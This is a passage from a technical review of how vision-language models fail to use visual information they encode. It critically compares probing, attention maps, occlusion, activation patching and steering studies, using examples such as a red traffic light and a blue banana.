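These comparisons show that the language model matters, but not that it compensates for missing detail. The encoders showed weaknesses only on grids of about 48 × 48, whereas the researchers compared the models' answers on grids of 12 × 12 and smaller, which the encoders preserved. Similarly, in BlindTest, LLaVA-OneVision was much better at naming a circled letter with a language model of 72 billion parameters than with one of 0.5 billion, although the encoder was the same. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that the language model may work as an extension of the encoder. This is possible because the visual tokens continue to exchange information inside the language model, but it can only rearrange the information it receives.

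It is better to probe the encoder from the finished VLM than the public version it came from, because developers often train the encoder together with the language model, which can improve it. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the original encoder scored 75.4% at 32 × 32, while the one inside the VLM scored 100%.

### When the probe has trained for the task and the model has not

A common objection is that the BlindTest probes, like the medical ones, learned from labelled examples while the VLMs had none. This doesn't mean that the information was missing, but "not successfully used" could then mean either that the model can extract the fact but failed on this occasion, or that it never learned to extract it. Rewording the question might help in the first case, while the second calls for training.

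In BlindTest, a probe trained only on circles that were clearly apart or clearly overlapping did badly on circles that nearly touched, although training on close pairs gave perfect scores with the same vectors. A language model with few near-touching circles in its training data could fail for the same reason.

Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model, and the large gains suggest that it had not learned to use available features. The results of fine-tuning on the coloured blocks suggest the same, but those for medical questions were mixed.

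The objection applies more strongly to some of the four studies than to others. Fu and colleagues trained nothing for five of their six readouts, although they chose the calculation and supplied the positions. The grid probe was trained on grids. VELens needs labels too, but a few dozen examples of each value are enough for good results, and a probe trained on seven colours can also recognise an eighth. VELens mostly relies on word rankings from the model's own output matrix, so it is closer to something the model could use without further training. Even so, the model doesn't apply that matrix to its visual tokens when it answers, and it has no access to the weights that the logistic regression gives to each layer.

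### What the share depends on

Evidence from Veikherman and colleagues favours utilisation failures as the main source of the two 7-billion-parameter models' errors about colours, materials and shapes in ordinary photographs, although their probe is least reliable for shape. The result doesn't carry over to every kind of question. To answer "Is the cat to the left of the dog?", a model needs the relation between the two animals, which a probe can't establish by detecting each one separately. To count objects, a model needs a way to avoid counting the same one twice. When a question needs outside knowledge, such as who made a car, the errors that remain after subtracting utilisation failures no longer measure missing visual information.

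The choice of probe affects the result. VELens counts evidence as present when the estimated probability passes a threshold, so a lower threshold would classify more of the same model's errors as utilisation failures. A weak probe leads to fewer being classified this way, as the linear probes on the coloured blocks showed.

A high share also doesn't mean that a model uses its visual information especially badly. LLaVA got 39.2% of the questions wrong, so a share of 84.4% corresponds to about 33 utilisation failures and 6 representation failures per 100 questions. If a perfect encoder removed those 6 and changed nothing else, the share would rise to 100%, even though the model would make fewer errors and use what it encodes no worse than before. Comparisons between models should therefore report the number of each kind of error per 100 questions along with the share.

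## What attention maps and attribution scores reveal about an error

A probe can show that a model encoded the red of the traffic light, but not which part of the photograph the answer "green" came from. Attention maps, which are easy to make but also easy to misread, seem to show this directly. If a map is bright over a green pedestrian signal, for example, the model appears to have read the wrong light.

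### How to make an attention map

The tester runs the model on the photograph and saves its attention weights. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads, and each one produces a separate map for every token after the image. The tester has to make three choices to combine these maps into one picture.

The tester has to choose which token's attention weights to examine. To explain the first word of the answer, the tester should use the last token of the prompt. If that first word is "green", the weights for "green" itself show what the model drew on for the next word. Evidence for a noun can also appear a word early. In captions examined in *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026), the map for "a" in "a horse" already covered the horse.

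The tester must also choose heads and layers. A common method is to average all the heads in a layer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this, then keeps only the 10% of layers whose maps best match evidence regions marked by people, which takes about 100 labelled examples. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average of all layers separated evidence patches from other patches with an AUC of 0.685. The AUC was 0.594 for the first half of the layers, 0.795 for the second half and 0.852 for the chosen layers. The choice of layers can therefore change whether the model appears to attend to the evidence.

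Finally, the tester rescales the weights so that they sum to one over the image and lays them out on the 24 × 24 grid. Rescaling hides how much attention the image received in total. If 95% of a token's attention goes to text, the remaining 5% can still produce a bright, sharp map. A large object also receives more attention than a small one even when attention is uniform, so the attention-based object locator in VELens divides the attention inside and outside the object's box by the number of visual tokens in each region.

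### Patches that attract attention whatever the question

Some image patches stay bright in an attention map whichever word the tester picks. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph in which "knife" and "cup" both attend strongly to the same irrelevant patches, which are called attention sinks. Language models also have sinks among their text tokens, such as the marker at the start of the sequence.

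Sinks have unusual hidden states. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the numbers at positions 1,415 and 2,533 become extremely large. Kang and colleagues measure this with

φ(x) = max( |x₁₄₁₅|, |x₂₅₃₃| ) / √( (1/D) Σ x_d² )

where x is the hidden state and D is its length, 4,096. The denominator is the typical size of a number in x. A token counts as a sink if φ is at least 20. When the researchers masked the visual sinks, the model's performance hardly changed. This is possible because a token with a large weight but a tiny value vector contributes little.

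Deleting the brightest patches from the map is unsafe because it can remove parts of the object the question is about. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) tried removing every image token that received more than 100 times, or 10 times, the share it would get if attention were spread evenly. In models built on Qwen3, 25% to 86% of the tokens above the threshold lay on that object. A better method is to make a second map with an unrelated question about the same photograph. If a patch is equally bright for "What colour is the light?" and "How many cars are parked?", its brightness does little to explain either answer.

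### Measuring the effect on the answer

Gradient-based attribution combines the attention on a patch with an estimate of its effect on a particular word. A simple version is

score of patch j = Aⱼ × ∂s/∂Aⱼ

where Aⱼ is the attention weight and s is the model's score for "green". The gradient ∂s/∂Aⱼ is the rate at which s changes as the weight increases. A sink with a weight of 0.30 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.03. A patch on the pedestrian signal with a weight of only 0.02 and a gradient of 4 scores 0.08, so it ranks higher. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all patches. However, a gradient describes a very small change and can be a poor guide to what would happen if the patch disappeared.

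Masking parts of the image directly tests whether the answer depends on them. In the standard version, called occlusion, the tester covers one cell of the image with grey, asks the question again and records how far the probability of the answer falls. An 8 × 8 map takes 65 runs, one for each cell and one for the full image. Occlusion requires only the model's answer probabilities, not access to its internals. Its main weakness is that it can miss redundant evidence. If two traffic lights show the same colour, hiding just one may barely change the probability, so both can score close to zero even though the answer depends on them.

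Gradients and occlusion can both explain a word the model did not choose, which helps diagnose errors. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) repeatedly selects the region that, when altered, most reduces a model's confidence in the correct answer. For the traffic light, this would show which regions support "red", and repeating the search with "green" would show which support the error. If the "red" map peaks on the car's light and the "green" map on the pedestrian signal, the model probably used the wrong light.

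### Whether a sharp map means a correct answer

People often trust an answer more when the map has one tight bright spot. Spatial entropy measures how spread out a map is:

H = −Σ mₛ log mₛ

Here mₛ is the share of image attention on patch s, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose an image has only four patches and the red lamp is in the first.

| Share of attention on patches 1 to 4 | Entropy |
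|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 |

For the second row, the sum is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.94. The third row has the same entropy, although most of the attention is on the wrong patch, because entropy depends only on how concentrated the attention is, not on where it falls.

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether the sharpness of attention predicts correctness in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged attention over heads and answer tokens and computed the entropy of each layer's map. They also counted the separate bright areas in each map and subtracted one, so a map with a single bright area scores zero. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of extra bright areas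 and −0.012 for entropy. Both 95% confidence intervals lay between −0.05 and 0.04, so any linear relation in the pooled data is very weak. Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, report the same experiments, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

Pooling different kinds of question could have hidden a relation between attention and correctness. In about 15% of 100 failures sampled from LLaVA-1.5, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. In about 22% of correct cases it was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. Mann and colleagues suggest that these opposite patterns explain the near-zero correlation. The patterns can't be the full explanation, because the attention measures also failed to predict correctness on POPE, which has only one kind of question (AUC between 0.501 and 0.505 in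 all three models).

Trained classifiers can extract a little more from attention maps. One that used 11 summary features of the maps reached 52% to 55% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For LLaVA-1.5, a small network trained on the complete maps from all 32 layers, or 18,432 numbers per question, reached an AUC of 0.725 on POPE. Attention therefore contains some information about correctness, but in a combination of layers and patches that a person would not see in a heatmap.

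On the same task, a probe trained to predict correctness from one hidden state reached 0.956. This gap is large, but it comes from one model, one benchmark and the best layer. A linear probe on LLaVA's last layer scored 0.620, less than the attention network, and the best hidden-state probe for PaliGemma scored 0.738. The comparison shows that some hidden states, but not all, predict correctness much better than attention does.

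### Attention on the evidence when the answer is wrong

Entropy does not show whether the attention was in the right place. Liu and colleagues tested this with pictures in which people had marked the region containing the evidence. At each layer, they compared attention to evidence patches with attention to other patches, separately for correct and incorrect answers. In models from several families, the deeper layers attended more to the evidence whether the answer was correct or incorrect. In one error, a model attended to the right text on a product, but its answer linked "logitech" with "nano receiver", two terms that probably often occur together in its training data.

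This helps explain why attention predicts correctness so poorly. If attention were on the evidence for 90 out of 100 correct answers and 90 out of 100 wrong ones, knowing that it was on the evidence wouldn't help tell them apart. However, the studies measured different properties, and neither reports how well the location of attention alone predicts correctness. Location may still matter for some errors, since Veikherman and colleagues corrected about a quarter of the errors where evidence was detected by increasing attention to the object.

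The maps don't establish Liu and colleagues' claim that the models perceived the evidence in such errors. If the lamp's visual tokens don't distinguish red from green, a model can attend to exactly the right tokens and still get no information about the colour. Mann and colleagues describe a similarly ambiguous case. Asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma concentrated its attention on the dog and wrongly answered "no". Attention on the dog doesn't show that the model extracted anything about the dog's neck. The logit lens was more informative here, because it showed "yes" gaining support in the early layers and losing it by layer 14.

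Liu and colleagues tested whether the models could do better with the same evidence by darkening the parts of each image that the attention maps did not highlight and asking the questions again. The tasks mostly involved finding text in documents, receipts and photographs. Exact-match accuracy rose by an average of 5.67 points over eight models, with the largest gain, 11.1 points, for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. That gain is weak evidence about the model's own attention, because the researchers had to use maps from Qwen2.5-VL for the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL models. In the four Qwen and Gemma models, accuracy rose by 4.6 to 6.5 points.

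Darkening adds no detail, so these gains show that the original images contained enough information to answer some of the failed questions. But the errors weren't necessarily utilisation failures, because darkening the background also changes the input to the vision encoder, which may then represent the evidence better than before.

### Testing a map by masking

A map is faithful if the regions it marks affect the answer. A tester can check this by masking the highest-scoring patches and measuring how often the answer changes or how much accuracy falls, then repeating the measurement with the same number of random patches masked. Any mask would cause some damage, so the difference between the two results measures how much more the marked regions matter than random ones.

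When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of image patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is causally necessary for extracting features, even though its shape doesn't predict correctness. But the result is hard to interpret because they report no control that masks random patches, and removing any 30% of an image may lower accuracy by several points.

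*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) included the control. Its model answered 83.8% of questions about small details correctly with the full images. Masking random regions lowered this to 77.7%, while masking the most-attended regions lowered it to 36.5%, so the map clearly found regions that mattered. However, the map comes from an added module that was rewarded during training for matching the attention of a separate vision-language model. The same test on an ordinary vision-language model could give a very different result.

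*AnswerMap* (2026) tested several kinds of map for Qwen3-VL-4B by covering the eight highest-scoring cells of each map, 12.5% of the image, and counting how many previously correct answers changed. Its own method cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips. It shows the model each strip alone and asks whether the thing in the question is there, so each map takes 16 queries. A cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row times that for its column. For a question about a lamp, if the row containing the lamp gets 0.9 and the column gets 0.8, the cell where they cross scores 0.72.

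| Map | What a cell's score measures | Answers changed, questions about text in photographs | Answers changed, questions about objects and relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | Whether strips through the cell are enough to recognise the thing | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | Effect of hiding the cell | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-based relevance | Attention weighted by its estimated effect on the answer | 36.8% | 17.1% |
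| Raw attention, best layer | Attention weight | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random cells | Nothing | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On questions about objects and relations, hiding the most-attended cells changed fewer answers than hiding random ones. *AnswerMap* attributes the poor results of attention to attention sinks. It used an attention layer chosen for its ability to locate described objects, so another layer might have done better on these questions. On three larger models, AnswerMap and occlusion scored within a point of each other, so the main reason to prefer AnswerMap is that it needs less computation.

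Raw attention maps are less reliable for some models than for others. Wahba and colleagues tested each map by removing the pixels it ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of the object's name fell. A larger fall gave a higher score. On ImageNet pictures, raw attention scored 0.18 for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 1.03 for their own method. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores were 0.67 and 0.75. Attention maps that are useful on LLaVA-1.5 may therefore be less useful on a newer model.

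Passing the test does not show that the attention produced the answer. If a person drew a box around the right object, the box would pass too, because covering the object removes the evidence. To test the attention, the tester has to leave the image unchanged and block the connections between tokens.

### Choosing heads by their effect

Blocking every head in turn for every word would take too long, so Wahba and colleagues estimate the result. For a head whose attention to a set of patches R is blocked, the score of the word should fall by about

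Δ ≈ Σⱼ∈R Aⱼ (Gⱼ − Ḡ) / (1 − Σⱼ∈R Aⱼ)

Gⱼ is the gradient of the word's score with respect to the weight Aⱼ, and Ḡ is the attention-weighted average gradient over all tokens. The formula subtracts Ḡ because the blocked attention moves to other tokens, which may also support the word. If a head gives the lamp a weight of 0.2, and the lamp's gradient is 3 and the average is 1, then the estimated fall in the score is 0.2 × (3 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.5.

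The method keeps the heads with the highest estimates and builds the map from their gradients. It kept 71 of the 1,024 heads to explain the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption. The method beat two recent word-level methods in 40 of 48 comparisons across six models, using the deletion test and a similar test that restores pixels to a blurred image.

Other evidence suggests that a few heads carry most of the useful signal. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) found that the average map of 20 selected heads still concentrated on the object in question, while the map of all the other heads largely did not. Selected heads need random controls, just as selected patches do. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), blocking the image attention of random control sets of 200 or 400 heads had little effect on the model's answers.

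### Evidence that passes through written reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. The final word may then draw mostly on that text and very little on the image, so its attention map can look empty even when the answer depends on the image. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the important detail is an officer's cap. Information about the cap reached the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Scoring only direct contributions ranked the cap 164th out of 176 image patches. Following the strongest path through the text raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

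To add up the paths, Yuan and colleagues put the estimated direct contribution of each token to each later one in a matrix W, scaled so that its largest entry is about 1. They then compute

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix and γ controls how much longer paths count. The entries of W² sum the contributions that pass through one intermediate token, those of W³ the ones that pass through two, and so on. Suppose γ is 1, the cap contributes 0.5 to "wearing", "wearing" contributes 0.4 to the answer, and the cap's direct contribution is 0.01. The path through "wearing" adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, twenty times the direct contribution.

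Removing image and text tokens in the order of this method's scores degraded the model's responses faster, on average over six benchmarks, than removing them in the order given by seven earlier methods. The method still depends on the estimates in W, and their errors multiply along a long path.

### Using a map to diagnose the traffic light

A map reveals an error most clearly when it marks the wrong object. If the map for "green" peaks on the pedestrian signal, and covering that signal changes the answer to "red" while covering random areas of the same size doesn't, the model was probably using the wrong light. Without the masking test, the peak could be an attention sink.

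Repairs based on a map also need the random control. When *AnswerMap* gave Qwen3-VL-4B a close-up of the region its map marked, 21 of 42 wrong answers (50%) became right. A close-up of a random region corrected 38%, so only about five of the 21 corrections can be credited to the map's choice of region.

If the attention map highlights the correct lamp but the model still answers "green", the location of the attention doesn't explain the error. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) found that models describing differences between images sometimes attended to the right region but gave it the wrong attribute. The paper infers that the models overrode visual evidence they had attended to. The maps alone can't support this inference, because the attended tokens may not have contained the right attribute. A probe on the lamp's visual tokens would help separate the two explanations.

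A map that shows little attention to the lamp is also ambiguous. *SPD-Faith Bench* treats very low attention to the relevant region as a failure to capture the visual signal, but information about the lamp's colour may have reached the last token indirectly, through the question tokens or a neighbouring visual token. Covering the lamp in the photograph is a better way to test whether the answer depended on it, because that affects all of these routes at once.

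## Testing whether a located signal causes the answer

Covering the lamp in the photograph shows whether the answer depends on it, but not which part of the model is responsible. A tester can investigate that by keeping the photograph unchanged and altering values inside the model while it runs. Ablation removes a component's output, activation patching replaces that output with one from another run, and steering adds a chosen vector to it. If the answer changes, the component can affect it, but an unchanged answer is much harder to interpret.

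### Removing part of the model

The simplest ablation sets the output of one attention head to zero and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Later layers may never have received zero from that head, so some researchers substitute an average. *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) uses the mean output of the other heads in the same layer. A tester can also ablate visual tokens or block attention between chosen tokens.

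Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, replaced the visual tokens covering an object with an average token. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy at naming the object fell from 58.1% to 19.4%. Replacing a similar number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it only to 56.6%.

They also left the tokens in place and blocked attention to them from all tokens after the image. Blocking attention in four layers at a time hurt performance most in the early and middle layers of the LLaVA models, and in the middle and later layers of InternVL3.5-8B. Blocking it in one layer at a time had a weaker effect, probably because the models gather information about an object over several layers. A tester who tried only single layers could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

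### Activation patching step by step

Suppose a model correctly says that a traffic light is red, and the tester wants to know which components carried the colour. Activation patching takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original photograph and the tester saves the output of every component.
2. In the corrupted run, the tester changes the photograph or its visual tokens so that the model no longer favours the right answer.
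3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted input again, but the tester restores one component's output from the clean run.

The tester scores each run by Δ, the logit of the correct word minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is the model's raw score for a token. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, define the indirect effect of a component C as

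IE(C) = Δ_patched(C) − Δ_corrupted

and the total effect as Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted. With made-up logits for the traffic light, the calculation looks like this:

| Run | Logit of "red" | Logit of "green" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Corrupted, with attention in layer 15 restored | 12 | 11 | 1 |

The indirect effect is 1 − (−2) = 3 and the total effect is 3 − (−2) = 5, so restoring this component recovers 60% of the drop in Δ caused by the corruption. The answer also flips back to "red". If Δ had risen only to −0.5, restoring the component would still have recovered 30% of the drop, but the answer would have stayed "green", so a tester who counted only flipped answers would have missed the effect.

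When the model's original answer is wrong, restoring parts of the clean run pulls the answer towards the error. If the model calls the red light green, for example, patching favours "green". Liu and colleagues saw this in five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which they asked about objects missing from the picture. Restoring one set of components favoured the correct answer when the model had been right (by 0.13 to 1.59 logits on average) and the wrong answer when it had been wrong (by 0.07 to 1.08). They infer that the model's non-visual output had taken over these components. But any component that passes on the model's conclusion, right or wrong, would show the same reversal. To explain an error, the tester needs to copy from a run that contains the correct answer.

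### Choosing what to change

A patching result reflects whatever differs between the two runs. Liu and colleagues added enough random noise to all visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance. This removes information about the lamp's position as well as its colour, so the test can't distinguish components that carry position from those that carry colour. Wang and colleagues warn that strong noise can also make the results unreliable by giving the model inputs unlike any in its training data.

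A more precise option is to edit one detail, as in a minimal pair. Wang and colleagues outlined the relevant region of each picture, changed it with an image editor and checked the results by hand. They discarded about 10% of the edits, which had failed or altered something else. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit and differently after it.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed the object and filled the gap with background. A model may still infer a missing traffic light from the crossing around it, so they kept only pictures in which the model stopped reporting the object once it was removed. This is a good way to trace how a model detects an object. For a question about colour, recolouring the lamp is better, because the question has no right answer when the picture has no lamp.

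### The blue banana experiments

A model that outputs "yellow" when shown a blue banana may still have encoded the blue. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues tested this in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), using ten open models of up to 72 billion parameters and 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours.

In the seven smaller models, linear probes detected the visual attribute with an AUC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the layers and about 0.99 by the middle. The probes' confidence was almost the same whether the model then favoured the colour in the picture or the usual one. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test.

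The study also compared seven models with each other. The gap between the logits of "blue" and "yellow" at the last layer correlated strongly with how often a model followed the picture (0.847), while the strength of the model's encoding correlated only weakly (0.198). The first correlation is nearly built in, because the study counts a model as following the picture when "blue" outscores "yellow" at the last layer. The average gap and the success rate therefore summarise the same comparison.

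That comparison is also an unreliable measure of some models' answers. It uses the logits for the first word of the answer, but in InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-NeXT the correct colour ranked between 69th and 559th at that position, so these models usually began with some other word. By this measure, InternVL2-8B followed the picture in 58% of cases, but in the paper's steering experiment its accuracy on 293 of the same pictures was 83.6%. Some of the "failures" in the probe analysis were therefore probably correct answers.

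For the causal test, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran nine of the models on 100 pairs of pictures, such as a blue banana and a yellow one. They copied hidden states at one middle layer from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run and counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow".

| Hidden states copied | Answers that changed to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 60–84% |
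| Image tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Last token only | 0–1% |

### Copying every token amounts to swapping the picture

If every hidden state at layer 12 comes from the yellow banana, layer 13 receives exactly what it would have received if the model had been shown the yellow banana from the start. The first word of the answer must then be the same as for that picture. This is true whichever layer the tester chooses, so the figure for all tokens isn't strong evidence that the chosen layer is where the conflict is resolved. In the cases where the answer didn't change to the usual colour, the model had either already given that colour or switched to a third one.

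When only the image tokens were copied, the answer changed about as often in most models as when all tokens were copied, even though the text tokens had already had several layers to take in the blue. The later layers must therefore still have been getting the colour from the image tokens. In Qwen2-VL-7B, however, 57% of answers changed, compared with 82% when all tokens were copied, so in some cases enough of the colour had already reached the text to keep the answer from changing.

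This also explains why copying the last token did nothing. After the patched layer, the last token could still attend to a blue banana. The same patch at the final layer would have to change the answer, because the model computes the first word from that token alone. The result from Nooralahzadeh and colleagues shows only that last-token patching fails at the middle layers they chose, though they conclude that it fails in vision-language models generally.

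These patches turned correct answers into wrong ones, which shows that the correct answers depended on the image tokens. They don't show that a model that wrongly answers "yellow" had encoded the blue and overridden it. A patch that turned "yellow" into "blue" would be better evidence of that, provided the patch didn't supply the blue itself.

### Steering towards the picture

The steering experiment in the same study comes closer to that test. From 200 of the pictures, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues computed

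d = mean h(unusual colour) − mean h(usual colour)

where h is the hidden state at one layer, averaged over tokens. They then added αd to the hidden state of every token while the model processed the other 293 pictures. The constant α sets the strength. In the table, the number of errors before steering is calculated from the accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Correct answers made wrong |
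|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.0% | 87.4% | 6 of 41 | 2 |
| InternVL2-8B | 83.6% | 87.0% | 16 of 48 | 6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4% | 91.8% | 11 of 34 | 1 |

The gains are small, but they are better evidence of utilisation failures than the patching results. The added vector is the same for every picture, so it can't supply the information that a particular banana is blue. Apart from lucky guesses, the colour in a repaired answer must have come from the model's own encoding of the picture. The numbers are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers report the best of five layers and apparently chose it using the same pictures.

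Steering worked best early in the network. In InternVL2-8B, it gained 3.4 points at layer 3 but no more than 0.3 at the layer where the logit lens showed the colour in the picture overtaking the object's usual colour. The layer where a decision becomes visible is therefore not necessarily a good place to change it.

### A study that found almost no effect

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, examined 200 wrong answers each from LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present. The study counted the correct answer as encoded if the logit lens ranked it first at the last token in at least one of a range of middle layers. This was true of 68% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model.

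Zhang then sorted the errors into three classes based on this result and each model's general tendency to answer "yes" (LLaVA) or "no" (the other two).

| Class | Wrong answer matches the lean? | Correct answer ranked first in a middle layer? | LLaVA | Qwen | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception failure | No | No | 0% | 12% | 50% |
| Encoded but disconnected | No | Yes | 74% | 9% | 8% |
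| Prior override | Yes | Either | 26% | 79% | 42% |

Zhang's "prior override" class doesn't require the model to have encoded the right answer, so it can include representation failures.

The test for encoding has a more serious weakness on yes/no questions. A middle layer had favoured "yes" in all 148 cases where LLaVA wrongly answered "no", but had favoured "no" in less than 5% of the 52 cases where it wrongly answered "yes". Middle layers that lean towards "yes" for almost any picture would produce this pattern without encoding anything about the object. Zhang's figures for the other two models are inconsistent, with one analysis showing the same split and the class counts implying a weaker one. Checking how often the same layers favour "yes" when the model correctly answers "no" would help to test this explanation.

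To test whether the middle-layer signal affects the answer, Zhang paired each error with another question that the model had answered correctly, called the donor. Zhang then copied the donor's hidden state at one token into the failed run and counted how often the wrong answer became right. This happened in 0 of 50 pairs for LLaVA, 0 of 44 for Qwen and at most 1 of 50 for InternVL3.

The choice of donors nearly guaranteed this result. Zhang required the donor question to have the opposite correct answer, so that copying its hidden state couldn't simply transplant the right answer. Suppose the model wrongly says "no" when the object is there. The donor is then a question to which the model correctly said "no", so its hidden state can only contribute another "no". Even a patch that completely determined the answer would leave it unchanged and count as having no effect.

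The samples are also small. With no flips in n independent pairs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

which is 7.1% for 50 pairs. Ruling out a flip rate of 5% would take at least 72 pairs without a flip. Zhang also reports no flips in 12,600 runs that patched single attention heads in Qwen, but these runs reuse the same 50 or so pairs, so they aren't 12,600 independent cases. The numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs given for this experiment also multiply to 100,800.

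In InternVL3, patching head 2 of layer 20 did correct some errors, 13 of 50 at first and 16 of 50 in a new sample. In the new sample, substituting random values of the same size corrected 7 errors, substituting zeros corrected 5, and patching another head in the same layer corrected none. The donors carried the wrong answer, so patching can't have corrected errors by copying the right one. Disturbing or zeroing this head may be enough to change some answers.

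Zhang also tried to repair the errors. Adding the word scores from LLaVA's layer 12 to the final scores corrected 122 of 142 "encoded but disconnected" errors and none of 51 "prior override" errors. For the other two models, a prompt that told them to say yes when in doubt corrected about 20% of the "prior override" errors and almost none of the rest. Zhang takes this as evidence that the classes reflect real differences in mechanism. However, in each case the class that improved contains the errors whose correct answer is "yes", so anything that pushes a model towards "yes" would have the same selective effect. Zhang also used the correct answers (oracle labels) to sort the errors, which a deployed system wouldn't have, and doesn't claim that overall accuracy improved.

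### Why the two patching studies seem to disagree

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the layers they patched cause the answer. Zhang concludes that the signal in the middle layers does not cause it, but their tests differed in almost every way.

| | Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before patching | Usually correct | Wrong |
| Source of the copied states | The same object in its usual colour | A different question with the opposite correct answer |
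| Tokens replaced | All, all image tokens, all text tokens, or the last one | One at a time |
| Change that counts as a flip | Picture's colour to usual colour | Wrong to correct |
| Sample per model | 100 pairs of pictures | 44 to 50 pairs of questions |
| Flips, last token only | 0–1% | 0–2% |
| Flips, all tokens | 60–84% | Not tested |

The two studies' results agree where they made a similar measurement. The high rates in one study come from replacing whole pictures, and the low rates in the other come partly from using donors that carried the wrong answer. Neither study shows whether a colour that the model encodes but doesn't use can influence the answer.

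### Tracing conflicts to attention heads

Patching single heads avoids the problem of swapping the whole picture. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed a model a blue strawberry and asked either what colour it was or what colour strawberries usually are. Only the question changed between the two runs, so patching could reveal components that choose between the picture and the model's knowledge. They scored a component by

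R = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target)

where Δ is the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue", the source is the run they copied from and the target is the run they changed. A score of 1 means that the patch moved the answer all the way to the source run's balance between the two words.

Here last-token patching did work, mostly in the second half of the network. Lietzow and colleagues identified 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads in five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters. Zeroing the ones that promoted the requested answer changed 68% to 96% of the answers about usual colours, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. They conclude that these models answer from the picture by default and need a few late heads to answer from knowledge.

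This is the reverse of the banana error. When asked for the usual colour of a wrongly coloured object, the models often named the colour in the picture and were right only 18% to 56% of the time. Lietzow and colleagues analysed only cases in which the model answered both questions correctly, so their results don't show whether the same heads cause a model to call a visibly blue banana yellow. The heads may also respond partly to the wording of the question. When the researchers kept the question fixed and changed the picture, removing the heads they found changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the picture, so visual answers also depend on particular heads in some models.

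Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, studied pictures with false captions, such as a dog labelled as a cat. They multiplied the output of individual attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL by constants from −10 to 10. Amplifying one head tenfold raised the model's accuracy at naming the pictured object from 34.5% to 47.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, but lowered its accuracy at reporting captions on every dataset, by up to 35 points. They also found a head that favoured whichever source the question asked about. Amplifying it raised accuracy on questions about the picture in all five datasets, but on questions about the caption in only two. Amplifying a head tenfold shows how it can affect the answer, but not how much it contributes in an ordinary run.

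### Two faults in medical models

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, looked for the attention heads that cause two dangerous errors in medical VLMs. In the first, a false sentence in the prompt makes the model misdiagnose an image it would otherwise have read correctly. In the second, the model names a diagnosis instead of answering "unknown" when the researchers hide the part of the image that is important for the diagnosis.

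For the false-sentence error, they first ran the model without the sentence and copied one layer's output at a time into the run with the sentence. Unlike Zhang's donors, these clean runs carried the correct answer. The layers that brought the model closest to its original preference formed a band in the middle of the network. Within that band, they removed heads one by one and selected those whose removal weakened the false sentence's influence without noticeably reducing accuracy on normal questions. They used a similar search for the second kind of error, weakening layers and then removing heads.

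| Test | No heads removed | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
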